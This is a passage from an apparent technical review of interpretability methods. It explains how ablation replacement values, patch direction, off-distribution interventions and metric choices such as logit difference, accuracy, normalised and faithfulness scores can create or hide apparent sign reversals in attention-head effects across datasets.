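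- **Task A:** the model sees $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $V$.
- **Task B:** the model sees $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $2U + W$.

The model must multiply $U$ by the same number on both tasks. The correct multiplier is 0 on task A and 2 on task B, so training settles on 1. The model then outputs $U + V$ on task A and $U + W$ on task B, and its squared error is 1 on each.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input in one head. With probability 4/9, the head that handles $U$ handles neither of the other inputs. Removing that head reduces the error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises the error on task B from 1 to 4.

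Both tasks have the same starting error, so it can't explain why the signs differ. The head also adds $U$ to the answer on both tasks, so this case is closer to copy suppression.

The proof shows that a well-trained model can still have such heads, but it may not explain the gains in real models. A language model can often identify the task from the prompt and adjust how it uses an input, whereas the simplified model has to use the input in a way that compromises between tasks. To find out whether the real gains also come with losses on other tasks, researchers could test each of the 12 chosen sets of heads on the three tasks it wasn't chosen for, which would take only 36 more measurements.

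## What is put in the component's place

A transformer has no "off" setting for a component such as an attention head, so researchers who ablate one have to choose a replacement value. That choice alone can change the sign of the effect on a single dataset, so it can also create or hide a reversal between two datasets.

### How the replacement value affects the sign

Let $c(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$. As before, its direct contribution to the logit difference is $u(x) \cdot c(x)$, where $u(x)$ is the direction that favours the right token over the wrong one. We can split its average over an evaluation set into two parts:

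$$\mathbb{E}[u \cdot c] = \mathbb{E}[u]\cdot\mathbb{E}[c] + \mathrm{Cov}(u,c)$$

The first term is the constant part, which the head would contribute if it wrote its average output on every prompt. The covariance is the prompt-dependent part, which the head adds by varying its output across prompts, for example by favouring Mary when Mary is the correct answer and John when John is.

If we ignore normalisation and the responses of later layers, replacing the head's output with a fixed vector $r$ has the effect

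$$\mathbb{E}[u]\cdot r - \mathbb{E}[u]\cdot\mathbb{E}[c] - \mathrm{Cov}(u,c)$$

Suppose a model must answer A or B, and B is usually right. A head pushes the model towards A on every prompt, and this constant part of its effect lowers the average log-probability of the right answer by 0.5 nats. The head also pushes harder towards A when A is right, and this prompt-dependent part raises the average by 0.3 nats.

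- Zero ablation ($r = 0$) removes both parts. The effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so the head seems to hinder.
- Mean ablation ($r = \mathbb{E}[c]$) removes only the prompt-dependent part. The effect is −0.3, so the head seems to help.

Neither answer is wrong. Zeroing tests everything the head writes, and mean ablation tests only how the head responds to differences between prompts.

Suppose a researcher chose this head on a discovery set where the constant part was +0.1 and the prompt-dependent part was again +0.3. For simplicity, assume $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is the same on both datasets, so only the head's average output differs.

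| Replacement value | Effect on the discovery set | Effect on the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Each dataset's own mean | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The discovery set's mean | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The effect reverses when the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros or with the discovery set's mean, but not when they recompute the mean for each dataset. The +0.3 in the last row includes an offset of +0.6, because the discovery set's mean favors A less than the head's usual output on the new dataset does.

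An offset can also hide a reversal. If the prompt-dependent part were +0.3 on one dataset and −0.2 on the other, ablation with each dataset's own mean would have effects of −0.3 and +0.2. A borrowed mean with an offset of −0.3 would change the second effect to −0.1, the same sign as the first.

A simple precaution is to balance the answers by pairing every prompt where A is right with a counterpart where B is right. Then $\mathbb{E}[u]$ is zero, and all three rows of the table depend only on the covariance. This is exact only for the direct effect, since later layers may still respond differently to each replacement.

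The result of mean ablation also depends on which prompts are used to compute the mean. If they all contain "not", the average output of a head that detects negation will include its usual response to "not", and mean ablation will leave that response in place. The mean for testing such a head should therefore include affirmative sentences as well.

Some researchers use resample ablation, which inserts the head's output from another prompt chosen at random. These outputs average to the mean, so the expected direct effect is the same as with mean ablation, but the random draw adds noise. When Gong and colleagues compared the same head in two conditions, they drew one replacement per head and used it in both. Doing the same would help when comparing two datasets.

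### Zero and mean ablation in practice

The choice of replacement doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for school-level maths problems. Zeroing them lowered the score on those problems by 40.6 points, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3. On a separate arithmetic test, the drops were 60.2 and 55.4 points.

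The choice of replacement mattered much more for the writers that Wang found in Pythia 1B, which are the heads that support the right label on the two rule tasks. Wang removed each task's writers in both ways, using the mean output on that task, and measured accuracy on 500 prompts.

| Task | Accuracy before | Writers zeroed | Writers replaced with their means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 57.6% | 41.6% | 43.0% |
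| Modular | 54.6% | 31.2% | 63.4% |

Replacing the writers with zeros hurts on both tasks, while replacing them with means hurts on the first and helps on the second. The gain on the second task is 8.8 points, or a net 44 prompts, which is too many to be chance. The two groups of writers differ slightly, so this isn't quite a sign reversal as defined earlier, but seven of the eight modular writers are also hierarchical writers.

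An uneven split between the labels could explain the modular result. The label depends on whether a divisor divides the sum of two digits, which it does in only 75 of the 256 possible combinations. If Wang's prompts sample these combinations evenly, a model that always gave the less common label would score about 29%, and one that always gave the more common label would score about 71%. The score of 31.2% after zeroing is close to 29%, and the rise to 63.4% brings it closer to 71%.

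The logit differences fit this explanation. Mean ablation of the modular writers lowered the average logit difference by 0.40 nats, compared with 0.99 for zeroing. The formula then gives a prompt-dependent part of about 0.40 and a constant part of about 0.59, so the writers seem to bias the model towards the more common label on every prompt. Zeroing removes that bias, while mean ablation keeps it and removes much of the information that could override it. The higher accuracy may therefore come from the model giving the more common label more often. Counting how often it gives each label would test this.

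The two methods can also give conflicting evidence about what a head does inside the model. In a small experiment on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, zeroing head L12H3 reduced the activity of a feature that responds to repeated words by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised that activity by 7%. The 7% rise doesn't show that the head is irrelevant to the feature, because every test prompt contained a repetition and the mean may have included some of the head's usual response to repetition.

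Using zeros can also make a circuit look better than it is when researchers keep only the circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), such a test preserved 33% of a model's predictions with zeros but only 3% with resampled outputs. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes the components that oppose the answer, which would include heads like L10H7. The answer's logit can therefore end up higher than in the intact model.

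### Optimal ablation and the case for zeros

According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean only slightly more principled. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_a(x), M(x))\right]$$

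Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component's output set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. Li and Janson start $a$ at the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

They argue that ablation can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts a value that disrupts later layers' computation, either because it signals a different input or because it is unlike anything that occurred in training. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as zero, a mean or a randomly drawn output, deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. Any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes must therefore come from spoofing.

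They also prove that no other replacement of this kind does less damage on average. The loss with a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the losses with particular constants, so it can't be lower than the lowest of those losses.

For the median component in the Mary and John task, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the other three methods for a typical component came from spoofing.

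Optimal ablation alone doesn't show whether a component helps or hurts, though. Li and Janson measure the change from the intact model's predictions, whether those were right or wrong. With a measure such as KL divergence, the intact model scores zero, the best possible value, so the measured damage can't be negative. To find out whether a head helps, one has to replace its output with the optimal constant and then measure something like the logit difference.

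The optimal constant also depends on the dataset. Although it is the same for every prompt, it can carry information about the dataset as a whole. If the model answers A on 90% of the prompts, for example, the best constant may favour A. Fitting a separate constant to each dataset therefore raises the same problem as recomputing the mean. A single constant fitted to a balanced mixture of both datasets would be worth trying.

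Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zero ablation for a different purpose. They study heads that become active when a model learns to reason through maths problems, and want to know what happens if those heads are turned off completely. Mean ablation requires averaging a head's output over comparable prompts, but their prompts vary widely in length and content, and a head's normal output may depend on how far the model has got in its reasoning.

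In a pilot test, mean ablation of five "reasoning" heads lowered the score on a maths competition from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of five heads from the original model. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that mean ablation could barely distinguish the groups. But the groups may have mattered about equally, and finding a larger difference between them doesn't by itself make a method better.

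Their results with zeros also show how hard such large interventions are to interpret. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads chosen for their role in answering trivia questions reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to zero. This seems to have broken the model rather than provided evidence about reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on one maths competition, the 2024 AIME, from 40.0% to 53.3%, but lowered it on another, the AMC, from 81.9% to 78.3%. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain amounts to four problems and could easily be due to chance.

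In a comparison between datasets, the choice between zeroing and mean ablation should depend on the claim. Zeroing suits a claim about the head's entire output. Mean ablation suits a claim that the head responds to something, such as "this head detects negation", provided that the mean is taken over prompts with and without negation. If the two methods give effects with different signs, the difference between the effects measures how much depends on the constant part of the head's output.

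### The direction and source of a patch

Patching and ablation measure different things. Suppose a head contributes +1.0 on the destination prompt and +3.0 on the source prompt. Zeroing its output on the destination prompt lowers the score by 1.0, while patching in its source output raises the score by 2.0. The two effects have opposite signs even though the head helps on both prompts.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, neither the effect of patching nor the effect of ablation limits the other without further assumptions. This is because patching depends on the difference between two prompts, while ablation depends only on the destination prompt. Zeroing GPT-2's negation heads lowered NES on xNot360, and pasting in their affirmative outputs raised it. These results don't contradict each other, even if both shifts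 were real.

The direction of a patch also affects more than the expected sign. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components that feed a third:

- **Both are necessary (AND).** Noising either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising one alone does nothing, because the other is still corrupted.
- **Either is sufficient (OR).** Denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising one alone does nothing, because the other still works.

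*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to components whose contributions add up, which both noising and denoising can find. A head could therefore have a clear effect under noising on one dataset and none on another because a backup head is active on the second. Denoising would show whether the head can still produce the behaviour on the second dataset.

The choice of source prompt decides which information the patch changes. In the Mary and John task, four heads tell the Name Mover Heads which name to avoid, mostly by its position in the sentence. Take the destination prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the signal is to avoid the second name. Here are three possible sources:

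| Source prompt | Right answer in the source | Name to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | First |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | John | Second |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | First |

If the signal were purely positional, patching these heads from the second source would change nothing, even though that prompt has a different right answer. Patching from the third, which has the same right answer as the original prompt, would push the model towards the wrong name. So patching heads that work identically on two datasets could give different results if the datasets use different kinds of source prompt.

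In a study of negation, a source prompt that only deletes "not" tests something different from one that also changes the subject or the rest of the sentence. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components, and a wide range of prompts that together vary everything in the hypothesis when testing a circuit. When two datasets are compared, the source prompts should change the same property in both.

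### States the model never reaches by itself

A replacement can also put the model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead researchers who patch a single direction in a component's activity instead of the whole component.

Their toy network takes a number $x$ and outputs the same number. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output doesn't depend on the first unit, and the second is always zero, so the output always equals the third.

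We now patch the direction that mixes the first two units equally, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This happens because the patch uses a difference in the first unit to activate the second, which is never active in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. It can mislead us into thinking we have found where the network stores $x$.

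"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the MLP of layer 8, the researchers trained a direction to change which of the two names the model would choose in the Mary and John task. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. Patching only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output reduced it by 13.5%, and patching all of the MLP's hidden activations increased it by 8%. Patching an MLP and patching a direction inside it can therefore have effects of opposite sign on the same prompts.

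In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. The test compares patching a direction with patching only the part of it that affects the output. They show that the third unit in the toy network also fails this test, even though it is the unit that actually determines the output. Patching the whole unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching only the part the test keeps changes it to 1.8. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's choice as intended on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure.

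The objection to the test is convincing, and a large gap between the two patches shouldn't be enough to dismiss a direction. But the toy example shows that a patch can produce the expected output by a route the network doesn't normally use. This matters for explaining why a component helps on one dataset and hurts on another, because the explanation has to hold when nobody is intervening.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention moved models away from their normal internal states. They consider this shift harmless for many claims if later layers ignore it or if it doesn't cross a boundary that affects the output. The shift becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, which can happen on some prompts but not others.

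In one small constructed network, a patch is meant to change the prediction from class B to class A, but it also activates a unit that is inactive on all normal inputs. The network also takes a numerical input called the context. When the context is below 0.75, the patched network predicts A, as intended. When it is between 0.75 and 1, the patched network predicts C, which it would never do at that level without the patch. If one dataset had contexts around 0.5 and another had contexts around 0.9, the same patch would succeed on the first and fail on the second. The failure would be evidence of a side effect of the patch, not of a change in the network's normal behaviour.

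Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by training interventions to stay close to normal states, but they don't have a reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. So the experiments that multiplied attention to a copied word by five or ten deserve some caution. On false statements in GPT-2, ablating the copy-suppression heads had the opposite effect to strengthening those heads, as we would expect if both interventions acted on the same function. The same check on true statements would make us more confident in that reversal.

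Staying close to normal states isn't enough if the experiment visits too few of them. Kadu and colleagues study what researchers can learn by patching one head at a time. Let $a$ and $b$ be the outputs of heads A and B, each measured as a change from its normal value, and suppose that B's output doesn't depend on A's. Compare two possible rules for the score:

$$y = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = b - 2ab$$

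Patching only B leaves $a = 0$, so both rules give $y = b$, and patching only A leaves $b = 0$, so both give $y = 0$. No experiment that patches one head at a time can therefore distinguish them. But a new dataset could change A's output to $a = 1$. The second rule would then become $y = -b$, and B's effect would have the opposite sign.

In 185 runs on three language models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one site at a time always picked up some trace of the interactions they considered. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction they expected from the connection between the two sites showed up more than ten times as strongly, in mean square, when they patched both. In the Mary and John circuit, interactions changed a Name Mover Head's effect only slightly on average. The largest change in a typical run was 17.4% of the head's usual effect, which is still far too small to reverse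 an effect of typical size.

Unequal patch strengths can distort a comparison. In one study, when single-site patches went beyond the normal range and joint patches did not, joint patching seemed worse at detecting something in 105 of 185 runs. Matching the ranges reduced that number to nine.

The same approach could test whether a change in head A reverses the effect of ablating head B. Researchers would ablate B on the first dataset twice, once with A's output fixed at its normal value and once with it fixed at the value from a matched prompt in the second dataset. If ablating B helps in one run and hurts in the other, the change in A is enough to reverse the effect.

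## How the metric creates or hides a reversal

The same ablation can raise one metric and lower another on a single prompt. Suppose a model is completing the Mary and John sentence, where "Mary" is right. Before an ablation it gives "Mary" a probability of 45%, "John" 35% and "the" 20%. Afterwards it gives them 40%, 5% and 55%. The common metrics then change as follows:

| Metric | Before | After | Effect | What the component seems to do |
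|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, Mary minus John | +0.25 | +2.08 | +1.83 | Hinder |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.80 | −0.92 | −0.12 | Help |
| Loss (lower is better) | 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 | Help |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 | Help |
| Accuracy, any token allowed | 1 | 0 | −1 | Help |
| Accuracy, only the two names allowed | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.53 | +0.53 | No direction |

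The logit difference rose because "John" lost far more probability than "Mary" did, but a third option was the most likely. This often happens in practice. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the Mary and John task. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, but when it could produce any token, it produced the right name only 71% of the time.

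Some papers add a second metric to guard against this. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports the probability of the right token minus that of the wrong one, for tasks where other tokens may absorb probability. In the example above, that difference also rises, from 0.10 to 0.35, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the logit of the model's original answer with the average logit of nine alternatives. That metric can rise even when one alternative overtakes the original answer, if the other eight fall far enough. But the paper also reports how often the model's top token changes, which would reveal the switch.

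The logit difference also has an advantage, because it ignores changes that affect both candidates equally. Zhang and Nanda describe a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names by the same amount. Ablating it doesn't change the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but it lowers the log-probability of the right answer on prompts where the answer is a name and raises it on prompts where it isn't. Log-probability would therefore show a sign reversal between two such datasets, while a logit difference between two names, or between two words that aren't names, would show no effect on either. This makes the logit difference better suited to claims about how the model chooses between the two candidates, while claims about how well it predicts the text call for log-probability.

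### When the average falls and accuracy rises

Average scores and accuracy can move in opposite directions even when there are only two possible answers. In Pythia 410M, Wang zeroed the writers and cancellers together on the modular task. The average logit difference fell by 0.14 nats (95% interval 0.03 to 0.26), but accuracy rose from 55.6% to 64.0%, a net gain of 42 prompts out of 500.

Five invented prompts show how this can happen:

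| Prompt | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | Stays right |
| 2 | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 | Stays right |
| 3 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 | Becomes right |
| 4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | Becomes right |
| 5 | −1.5 | −1.3 | +0.2 | Stays wrong |
| Average | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 2 right, then 4 |

The model loses a lot of confidence on two prompts it still gets right, and gains a little on two it had narrowly got wrong. The average score depends on the size of each change, while accuracy depends only on which scores cross zero.

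The metrics disagreed in more cases when Wang replaced both groups with their mean outputs. The average logit difference fell while accuracy rose in all six combinations of model and task.

| Task | Model | Change in logit difference | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 410M | −0.172 | 54.6% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical | 1B | −0.337 | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| Hierarchical | 1.4B | −0.236 | 60.8% | 63.4% |
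| Modular | 410M | −0.232 | 55.6% | 66.6% |
| Modular | 1B | −0.254 | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| Modular | 1.4B | −0.255 | 56.2% | 64.4% |

All six falls are distinguishable from zero. The smallest gain in accuracy amounts to only eight prompts and could be due to chance, but the gains on the modular task are much larger. As when Wang replaced the writers alone, the models may simply be giving the more common label more often, with less confidence.

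As a group, these heads improve the logit difference but reduce accuracy. A researcher who measured the logit difference on one dataset and accuracy on another could therefore find an apparent reversal that comes from the metrics rather than the data.

Average probability and average log-probability can also move in opposite directions. Suppose an ablation raises the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.01 to 0.001 on another. The average probability rises by about 0.20, but the average log-probability falls by 0.86 nats, because log-probability gives much more weight to changes in answers that already had a low probability.

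### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy can't rise above 100% or fall below zero, so it can hide one side of a reversal. When Mueller and colleagues allowed only the two names as answers, GPT-2 small scored 100% on the Mary and John task. Ablating the copy-suppression head L10H7 raises the logit difference on this task, but accuracy can't improve. If ablating the head lowered accuracy on a second dataset, we would see that harm but miss the benefit on the Mary and John task.

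Accuracy also responds weakly to damage when it is near its ceiling. If the correct name leads by 3.5 nats on most prompts, an ablation can remove 2 nats from each lead without changing many answers.

The opposite problem occurs when accuracy is already at zero. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small got 0% of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, however useful the removed component was. On easy four-choice science questions, it scored 3% when it could produce any token and 23% when only the answer letters counted. The second score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the 3% reflects whether GPT-2 produces an answer letter more than what it knows.

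Probability also cannot fall below zero, and Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that this can hide harmful heads. They patched head outputs from normal Mary and John prompts into corrupted prompts, where the second "John" was changed to "Mary". The model gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03 on the corrupted prompts, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, while a helpful head could raise it by up to 0.97.

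Probability can hide a head's harmful effect because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which for harmful heads meant a change in probability below −0.027. L11H10, one of the two known negative heads, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. When they used logit difference instead, they detected both heads. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither negative head using probability. They recommended avoiding probability as a metric for this reason. Log-probability doesn't have this floor, since a fall in probability from 0.03 to 0.003 changes it by −2.3 nats.

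### Normalised scores with a negative divisor

Researchers often rescale the effect of a denoising patch so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery of the clean score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Dividing by the clean score minus the corrupted score works as intended when the model scores higher on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. If it scores lower, the divisor is negative and the sign of the result flips. This happens, for example, when the two prompts have opposite right answers and the model gets both wrong.

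| Case | Clean | Corrupted | Patched | Raw effect | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right on the clean prompt | +3 | −3 | −1 | +2 | +0.33 |
| Model wrong, patch raises the metric | −1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | −0.50 |
| Model wrong, patch lowers the metric | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.50 |

In the first two rows, the normalised scores have opposite signs even though the patch raised the metric both times. In the first and third rows, the raw effects have opposite signs, but normalisation hides this. The normalised score does measure whether the patch moved the model towards its clean behaviour, but when the clean behaviour is a wrong answer, moving towards it makes the model worse.

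*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) gives a real example with a negative divisor. Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single question, and scored each answer by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.17 on the original prompt and 0.39 on the corrupted one. The circuit scored 0.09, lower than both, yet its normalised score was 1.32, which would usually mean it outperformed the full model.

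Wu and Barez propose a different score, which is 1 when the circuit matches the full model and falls to 0 as the gap between them grows to the size of the divisor:

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{circuit}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The circuit in the example scores 0.68. This metric better measures how closely a circuit matches the model, but the absolute value removes the direction of the gap, so the score can't show a sign reversal.

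Another solution is to drop prompts with small or negative divisors. Wang assigned roles to heads using only prompt pairs with a divisor above 0.5 nats, which left 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs in each setting. This prevents a negative divisor from flipping the sign, but the roles describe only the prompts on which the model responded to the change of rule in the expected direction. A head could have the opposite effect on the excluded prompts.

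### Faithfulness scores

Normalisation causes similar problems in faithfulness scores, which measure how much of a model's behaviour a circuit preserves on its own. For example, the Mary and John circuit's score of 87% is its average logit difference divided by the full model's.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much that faithfulness score depends on the method. When they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. The score was also consistently higher when the right name came second in the sentence rather than first. On single prompts, some scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

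Miller and colleagues also found that the result changed substantially if they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. The circuit's percentages are 75% and 1,000%, which average 537.5%. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.0 for the circuit and 2.05 for the full model, or about 98%. The two results differ so much because the full model's logit difference on the second prompt is close to zero, which makes that prompt's percentage very large.

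- Dividing the averages gives 4.0/4.1, or 98%.
- Averaging the two percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%.

If the full model's second logit difference is −0.1 instead, dividing the averages gives 103%, but averaging the percentages gives −463%. A small change on one prompt has reversed the sign of the averaged percentage.

Both methods are still used. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic errors, averages the percentages, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides the averages. Dividing the averages is safer, but it doesn't help when the model's average score on a whole dataset is near or below the baseline, because the divisor is then small or negative too.

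Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the full model's response to the change of prompt was close to zero. The raw gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller on those prompts than elsewhere, so the extreme scores came from dividing by a number near zero, not from an unusually bad circuit. Negative divisors were very rare in their data, which came from simple tasks that the models handle well. Negative divisors would be more common on a dataset where the model is often wrong.

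A reversal can also appear in the model's output itself, without any division to normalise a score. Wu, Tonin and Cevher describe a single case in which they selected a circuit on one sentence to encourage plural verbs, but patching it on another sentence encouraged singular verbs.

### KL divergence and absolute effects

KL divergence from the intact model is never negative, so it can't show a sign reversal on its own.

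Zhang and Nanda used a signed version. They measured how far the corrupted run's predictions were from the clean run's, then subtracted the distance that remained after the patch. A positive result means the patch brought the predictions closer to the clean ones. As with normalised scores, this is an improvement only if the clean predictions were good.

Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects also discards the sign, and this can affect which heads a study examines. Wang ranked all heads by the absolute effect of mean ablation and checked how many known writers and cancellers were in the top 20. These are the totals for the three models:

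| Task | Writers in the top 20 | Cancellers in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 1 of 27 (4%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Modular | 16 of 27 (59%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |

A researcher who studied only the known heads from each list would see mostly cancellers on one task and mostly writers on the other. The important heads would seem to hinder on the first task and help on the second, even if no head had changed its role. The full lists might not show such a clear contrast, because heads in neither group filled most of the places (50 of 60 on the hierarchical task and 43 of 60 on the modular one).

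Absolute ranking is reasonable for some purposes. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness both to find the components that improve performance and to find everything that affects it. They therefore use a separate score for each goal. The first measures how well a circuit performs, and they build circuits for it from the connections with the most positive effects. The second measures how closely a circuit matches the full model, and they build circuits for it from the connections with the largest effects of either sign. A head whose effect reverses between datasets could belong to the second kind of circuit on both datasets, but to the first kind on only one.

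Combining the two approaches carelessly produces odd results. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selected components by absolute effect and found a circuit in Pythia 70M with a faithfulness of 3.48, where 1 is a perfect match with the full model. The score may be this high because the selection left out many components whose small negative effects add up. As the researchers added components with smaller effects, the score slowly approached 1, though not steadily.

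Some newer methods use the sign of a component's score but remove components whose sign varies. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) noticed that some connections have positive scores on some samples of a task and negative scores on others. They resampled the training prompts many times and kept only the connections whose sign was consistent. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the most positive scores.

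*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach, together with a better selection algorithm, matched or slightly improved on the best earlier methods in most tests. On multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, however, its average distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for a standard method. The filter may be useful for building a compact circuit, but anyone studying sign reversals should look at the connections it removes.

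### Which metrics to report together

*MIB* acknowledges that no choice of metric is perfect, and several recent papers report more than one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, gives the KL divergence, the average probability of the right token, and how often that token is among the model's top one, five or ten. For a claim that an effect reverses between two datasets, the following would cover most of the problems above:

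1. **The log-probabilities of the right and wrong tokens, separately, before and after the intervention.** Subtracting one from the other gives the logit difference, and the separate values show whether the right answer gained or the wrong one merely lost.
2. **Accuracy among the candidate answers and accuracy with any token allowed.** A gap between them reveals a third option. The numbers of answers that became right and became wrong are more informative than the net change.
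3. **The raw clean, corrupted and patched scores beside any normalised score.** A reader can then see whether the divisor was small or negative.
4. **KL divergence, as a measure of size only.** A large value with a logit difference near zero means that the intervention did something the logit difference doesn't capture.

Miller and colleagues advise reporting the worst case as well as the average, since a circuit can match the model on average but fail on many individual prompts. Researchers should also choose their main metric before running the ablation. Otherwise, with six metrics and two datasets, they would have many chances to find two effects with opposite signs.

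## Mixed datasets and tests of whether a reversal is real

Even with a well-chosen metric, an average effect can change sign because two evaluation sets contain the same kinds of prompt in different proportions. Suppose ablating a head raises the logit difference by 0.6 nats on one kind of prompt and lowers it by 0.4 nats on another. If the first kind makes up a fraction $w$ of the dataset, the average effect is

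$$E = 0.6w - 0.4(1-w) = w - 0.4$$

The effects cancel when the first kind of prompt makes up 40% of the data. At 70% the average effect is +0.3, and at 20% it is −0.2. Two researchers using the 70% and 20% datasets would report opposite effects, even though the head affects each kind of prompt in the same way in both.

For any number of groups, with shares $w_g$ and average effects $E_g$, the dataset's effect is the weighted sum

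$$E_D = \sum_g w_g E_g$$

The copy-suppression formula has this form, with the prompts grouped by whether the copied token is right.

An average near zero can mislead too. If the mixture is 40/60 and the effects don't vary within each group, the standard deviation across all prompts is 0.49 nats, and 400 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to +0.05. That looks like good evidence that the head has no effect, although ablating it changes the score by at least 0.4 nats on every prompt.

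To check whether the mixture explains a reversal, we can measure each group's effect in both datasets and then average the effects using the same weights for both. Suppose the first group makes up 70% of one dataset and 20% of the other. In the 70% dataset, the two groups' effects are +0.6 and −0.4, which average to +0.30. If the 20% dataset has the same two effects, reweighting it to 70/30 also gives +0.30, and the reversal disappears. If its effects are instead −0.1 and −0.3, reweighting only moves its average from −0.26 to −0.16, so the datasets differ in something besides the mixture.

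A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so when the mixture alone causes a reversal, the head must help on one group and hurt on another. We still have to explain that difference, but we can study it within a single dataset.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short forum post, describes two cases where an average hid such differences. In one, the average over the Mary and John prompts suggested that a feature of the model's attention output was involved in the task, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The other case, described below, concerned steering vectors. The post suggests reporting the variance of an effect alongside its mean, but warns that trying many ways to split the data in the hope that one explains the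 variance looks like p-hacking.

### Why this isn't confounding

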